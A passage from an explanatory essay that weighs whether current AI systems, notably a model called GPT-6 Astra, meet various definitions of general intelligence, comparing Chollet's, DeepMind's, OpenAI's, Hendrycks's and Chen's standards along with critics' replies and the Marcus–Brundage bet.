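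Choosing a promising approach to a theorem takes judgement, and Lean checks only the proof, not the choice of approach. But a finished proof shows that the choices leading to it were good, and reinforcement learning can then reinforce them. It may never become clear whether an accountant was right to believe a client, so a model has much less feedback to learn from on such decisions.

The strong version of this explanation is hard to maintain. Anthropic describes the model behind the Fermat run as general-purpose, so it wasn't built only to prove theorems. A model that could handle only familiar problems should also have failed on the Riemann hypothesis and on the unseen games of ARC-AGI-3. A weaker version is still plausible, because mathematics and the games both have fixed rules and a definite goal. Understanding AI raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics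 but struggle to plan a wedding. The couple change their minds, the relatives disagree about what counts as success, and the planner gets only one attempt.

On present evidence, uneven training probably explains more of the gap than a lack of general ability does, and missing context explains a good part of the rest. Both causes can easily be present at once, since a developer can't train a model on judgements that depend on records the developer never sees.

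The agents' daily use inside OpenAI and Google is probably the closest thing to a trial with company records. It lacks a control, because staff choose which tasks to hand over and nobody gives the same tasks to the same model without access to the records. A company could run the trial by giving one team's agents, but not another's, access to its records, with the same model and budget for both. It would need to sort the tasks beforehand by whether a program can check the result and whether the company has dealt with anything similar before. If the agents with the records did better only on checkable tasks, adding more records would not be the way to improve their work on the others.

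## What would count as general intelligence

Whether a system that can solve famous math problems but still makes mistakes in ordinary work counts as generally intelligent depends on the definition. It can also depend on whether the system may use memory and tools outside its weights.

### Five definitions

*Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools* explains that François Chollet, in 2019, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from familiar ones. If two people with the same background become equally good at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's measure.

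On this view, skill that comes from an enormous amount of training is poor evidence of intelligence. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, argues similarly in Musser's article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn better than they do. But GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on nearly all levels of ARC-AGI-3, so it can learn quickly once its training is over. Under Chollet's definition, that training still has to be counted even if it is likened to human evolution, because the definition adjusts for built-in knowledge as well as experience.

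Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) separate breadth from performance. A general system handles a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills, and its level depends on how well it performs compared with people. "Emerging" means about as good as an unskilled adult, and "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult. The higher levels require reaching the 90th percentile, then the 99th, and finally beating everyone. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), they rated language models as Emerging, and no deployed system had reached Competent when they wrote. Current models are harder to place, because one that beats nearly every mathematician but does worse than a typical office worker at routine tasks could get almost any level, depending on which tasks the tester includes.

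OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra failed most of the professional tasks in AutomationBench, so it probably doesn't meet this standard. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects that a narrow technology, such as the iPhone, can also be very profitable.

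Their own definition, which they turn into a score, is an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The fifth definition, an informal one, is a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks a person can. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues used it in February 2026 to argue in the journal *Nature* that AGI already exists.

The definitions treat outside help differently, and most of them leave something unclear:

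| Definition | Do memory and tools outside the weights count? |
|---|---|
| Chollet | Yes, if they are general, but not help designed for one task |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Probably, because the levels measure results and not methods |
| OpenAI's charter | Presumably, because employers pay for finished work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Unclear, though they warn that such help can hide missing abilities |
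| Almost all cognitive tasks | Not stated |

### How the ten-ability score works

Hendrycks and colleagues start from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over about a century by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together. One standard version lists 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones and based their ten abilities on the rest, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

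Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, divided among narrower abilities. A person tests the model on suitable tasks and awards the points. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, deduction is worth 2 points, finding a rule from examples 4, working out what other people believe 2, and planning 1. The last point is for adaptation, which means inferring an unstated rule from feedback on right and wrong answers. GPT-5 earned 7 of the 10 points, losing 2 on finding rules from examples and 1 on adaptation. The points for all ten abilities add up to the AGI score, and 100% counts as AGI.

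| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model* still used the 2025 figures in November. A newer model would probably score higher in some of the areas where GPT-5 scored low. For instance, GPT-5 got 0 for adaptation, which is much of what ARC-AGI-3 tests.

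The most important score is the zero for storing long-term memories. The questions test whether a model remembers what the user said or showed it in earlier sessions, such as an address, the plot of a film from last weekend, or a new format for the balance sheet, and neither model had any appreciable ability to do so.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn against "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to compensate for a serious weakness. A very long context window can stand in for long-term memory, but it takes a lot of computation and, they argue, fails on work that builds on weeks of experience. A search tool can compensate for unreliable recall, but it doesn't give a model a memory of its own experience. They suggest that one proper solution would be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. They worry that people who mistake these workarounds for real breadth will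 misjudge when AGI will arrive.

This warning doesn't fit well with their own test questions. A model with a decent notes file could look up the address and the new balance-sheet format, and the questions wouldn't reveal that it had used notes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies the same gap. Hendrycks and colleagues took the list of abilities from established psychology, but testers still have to choose what memory a system may use, how much each ability counts, and how to combine the results.

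Adding up the points also lets strengths hide weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure built from averages that penalise uneven results, as the blog post *Continual Learning* explains. One such average is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5's geometric mean is 0 because one of its scores is 0. A single point for memory would raise it to 49%, but would raise the ordinary average only from 57% to 58%, so neither number is much use without the separate scores.

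### One system under three definitions

We can work out whether outside memory changes the answer for GPT-6 Astra. With outside memory, software saves notes or reasoning from earlier requests and gives them back to the model, which would otherwise receive only the current request.

| Definition | Without outside memory | With outside memory |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new skills as efficiently as people, judged only by ARC-AGI-3 | Almost certainly no | Yes |
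| A score of 100% from Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Possible, if notes count |
| Almost all cognitive tasks, as Chen and colleagues apply it | Yes | Yes |

The answer changes in the top row. Astra scored 99.9% when the software kept Astra's reasoning and 62.7% when it kept only the notes Astra chose to write. Even the lower score depended on some outside memory, because without any, Astra couldn't compare the grid before and after a move and could hardly discover what the move did. But the games are only a small part of what ARC Prize means by AGI, and no one has shown that Astra can learn every skill a person can, with or without notes.

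In the middle row, the answer changes from impossible to possible. If Astra earned every point for the other nine abilities, it would score 90% without notes and up to 100% with them. Nobody has published its scores, and it may well lose points on those nine. A tester who treats notes as a workaround would still give it at most 90%.

The bottom row doesn't change because Chen and colleagues rely on things a model can do in a single session, such as holding a conversation or solving an olympiad problem. People with severe amnesia can do these too, and we don't usually say that they lack general intelligence. But read literally, "almost all cognitive tasks" includes learning a new job over several months. Astra can't do this without outside memory, and the evidence that notes are enough is weak. A strict reader using the same definition would therefore answer no in both columns.

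In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it a detail whether a system remembers through its weights or by writing things down, as long as it can learn and adapt to what the user needs. He added that notes and fairly short context windows had worked much better than people expected two years earlier. He is right that results matter more to a customer than mechanism, but this doesn't settle the question, because notes seem to store facts better than skills.

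### The case that AGI already exists

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued as early as 2023 that language models were already generally intelligent, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely write. Predicting text requires a lot of knowledge about the world, and once a model has mastered language, people can ask it to do almost anything.

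This doesn't hold for people, who can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning in this way. His distinction is useful, but it makes AGI a modest achievement. If a model that could barely write was already AGI, we learn little about whether a system can do anyone's job from knowing that it is AGI.

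Chen and his colleagues, all then listed as faculty at the University of California, San Diego, set a higher standard. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, explains that they first removed four requirements they considered unfair: that a general intelligence be perfect, master every field, think the way people do, and exceed human ability. No individual person would meet all four.

Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They judged that the best models had reached the first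 two tiers, and that almost no human reaches the third.

Their central argument is about consistency. We infer other people's intelligence from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we usually accept much weaker evidence than models now provide. So if individual people have general intelligence, current models have it too. They also answered a series of objections, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and the blog post *Well, That Happened Fast* quote in part:

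| Objection | Answer from Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Models only recombine their training data | They solve new, unpublished maths problems, and human intelligence might work in a similar way |
| They have no model of the world | A system has one if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different |
| They form no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent even if it spoke only when someone consulted it |
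| They have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| They make things up | People also have false memories and biases |
| They need far more data than children | A chess master who took ten years to train plays as well as one who took a year |

The first answer is stronger now that models have helped prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century. The last answer is true of chess skill but doesn't answer Chollet, who is interested in how quickly the player improved. An employer may not care how long an accountant's training took, but will care how quickly the accountant learns the firm's accounts.

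People in industry gave much less argument for their claims. Brockman told Stratechery that the "AGI era" had begun, and that either Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold. The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers, also quotes him as saying that, for him, "we're there". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, three days after Astra's release.

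Huang had a commercial reason to say this. His post also pointed out that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web (2026). He was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he had already said in March that AGI existed. He defined it then as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, according to Fortune (2026), but he didn't mention this test in September. Gil Luria, an analyst, told Fortune that Astra could do this in theory, but that it remained hypothetical until someone built such a business with an AI model.

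### What the critics answered

Several replies to Chen and colleagues concern their definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, notes that they slip from discussing general intelligence to claiming AGI. The difference matters because a system could be general in Agüera y Arcas's weak sense without being able to do almost everything people can. Daniel Story made the related objection on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define AGI by comparison with people, then accuse critics of bias towards humans when they mention tasks that require a body. The definition could avoid this problem by excluding physical tasks, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, but it would need to say so.

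Will Conner, another commenter, thought the example of the Oracle of Delphi didn't answer people who think general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. It shows only that something can be intelligent in some sense without doing this. Conner is right that the example assumes what it should prove. But an accountant's employer wants a system that pursues the employer's goals, so a system without goals of its own might still do most of the work that AGI should cover.

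The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. In principle, a big enough table could list a good answer to every possible question, and nobody would call the table intelligent, so good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. The argument is weaker evidence about real models, because they can't contain such a table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible inputs of just 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. A model with a trillion weights must produce its answers some other way. Maudlin replied that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being that large, as language models do, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

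He has a better argument about evidence. When a person answers well, we also know that they have a human brain, which rightly affects what we conclude. A language model came about very differently, so the same answers might have a different explanation. This is a good reason to test models more thoroughly than people, for example on altered versions of familiar questions, but not to ignore the results.

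Vannacci (2026) took the argument further in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*. He wrote that nobody fully knows how human minds produce behaviour, but we know that language models work by statistically predicting tokens, and this explains what they do without any need for intelligence. On his view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain. It is hard to see how any machine could pass this test, since engineers build machines on known principles. People would fail it too if neuroscience ever fully explained their behaviour. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also doesn't explain how it found a particular proof, just as knowing that neurons fire doesn't explain how Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

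The most substantial reply came from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their response in *Nature*. They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, that companies can train for them, and that success on many benchmarks doesn't establish flexibility in the real world. One of their examples is a study in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but comparing them alone would have missed a difference in how people and models handled thin or conflicting evidence. People tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while models gave confident answers.

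Some of their argument now looks weak. They played down AI's mathematical results as quick searches through existing techniques on problems that were sometimes merely obscure, but that description doesn't fit the Riemann hypothesis. They also cited a 2025 estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but an economic forecast is weak evidence about what a system can do. Their main point has held up better. The gap between METR's benchmark and the success rates inside OpenAI and Google suggests that test results still overstate how well models handle ordinary work, even if differences in how people timed the tasks explain much of the gap.

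### Astra and the proposed tests

Four days after Huang's post, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra with tests researchers had proposed over the years. It noted that neither Huang nor Brockman had given a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted one.

Astra's results covered only part of the list. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. Some other proposals, such as Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, need a robot. Astra had strong results in mathematics, computer use and unfamiliar games, but even with tools it scored only 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

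AGI Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. In the same week, OpenAI disclosed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only formalised and checked it. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not of the range of Astra's abilities.

The society's list includes ten tasks from a bet between Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed in December 2024 that doing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one of Marcus's. They described four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults,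 two as expert work and four as the limit of human ability, which matches the order of their list:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
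| Limit of human ability | Write a Pulitzer-level book; write an Oscar-level screenplay; make a Nobel-level discovery; turn published proofs into a form a computer can check |

Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the bet's tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. Some of the hardest now look easier than they did then. The bet allows roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task, and Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have cost about $300,000 in output tokens at Astra's list price. Success on the proof-conversion task therefore looks likely, although the judges may require 20 correct conversions out of 20. The Riemann proof is less clearly a success on the discovery task, because a mathematician chose the main approach and the task allows little or no human involvement. Astra's results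 on grid puzzles suggest it could learn many video games, but the bet requires a system that can learn "almost any" game.

Only six of the ten tasks are at ordinary or expert level, so a system needs at least two from the hardest group to reach eight. Hardly anyone alive could pass, so failing is poor evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. The bet is still reasonable, because passing would be strong evidence of generality.

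### Moving goalposts and lowering the bar

People who think AGI has arrived accuse critics of moving the goalposts. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes this charge against Marcus. Marcus helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, but answered Huang by pointing to the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The charge is fair about those tasks. It also applies to anyone who once said original mathematics would prove general intelligence and now dismisses it. But Marcus set out his tasks before Astra existed, and his conclusion doesn't depend on them, because nobody has shown that Astra scores 100% on the definition he helped write.

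Some of the critics' requirements are as old as the idea of AGI. When the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, he meant systems that could work in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point to a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, based on achieving goals in a wide range of environments. Chollet's emphasis on learning predates GPT-3. People who still ask for reliability at ordinary work, or for the ability to learn a new job, haven't changed the standard.

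The opposite charge is that companies have lowered the standard. It applies most clearly to Huang, who gave a test in March but none in September. It also applies to Brockman, because "most people's AGI threshold" is a much looser standard than the one in OpenAI's charter. The charge is less fair to Chen and colleagues, who stated their definition and were right that critics sometimes demand more of a machine than of any person. But they began with almost all the cognitive tasks people can do, then offered evidence about a much smaller set, with little on work that lasts for months.

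Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that generality alone was enough, so they didn't weaken the definition to suit a product launch either. Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field when few others took it seriously, told Musser that many researchers then expected machines to pass the human level and keep going, because that level is "an arbitrary point". Many people now use "AGI" to mean something beyond human ability, which makes the older meaning sound like a lowered standard.

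*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) recommends that researchers choose more specific goals. An accounting firm, for example, could assess whether a system can keep a new client's books for a year, learn from corrections and recognise when it needs help. A system would not need to meet any of the five definitions to do this job well, and meeting one would not guarantee that it could.
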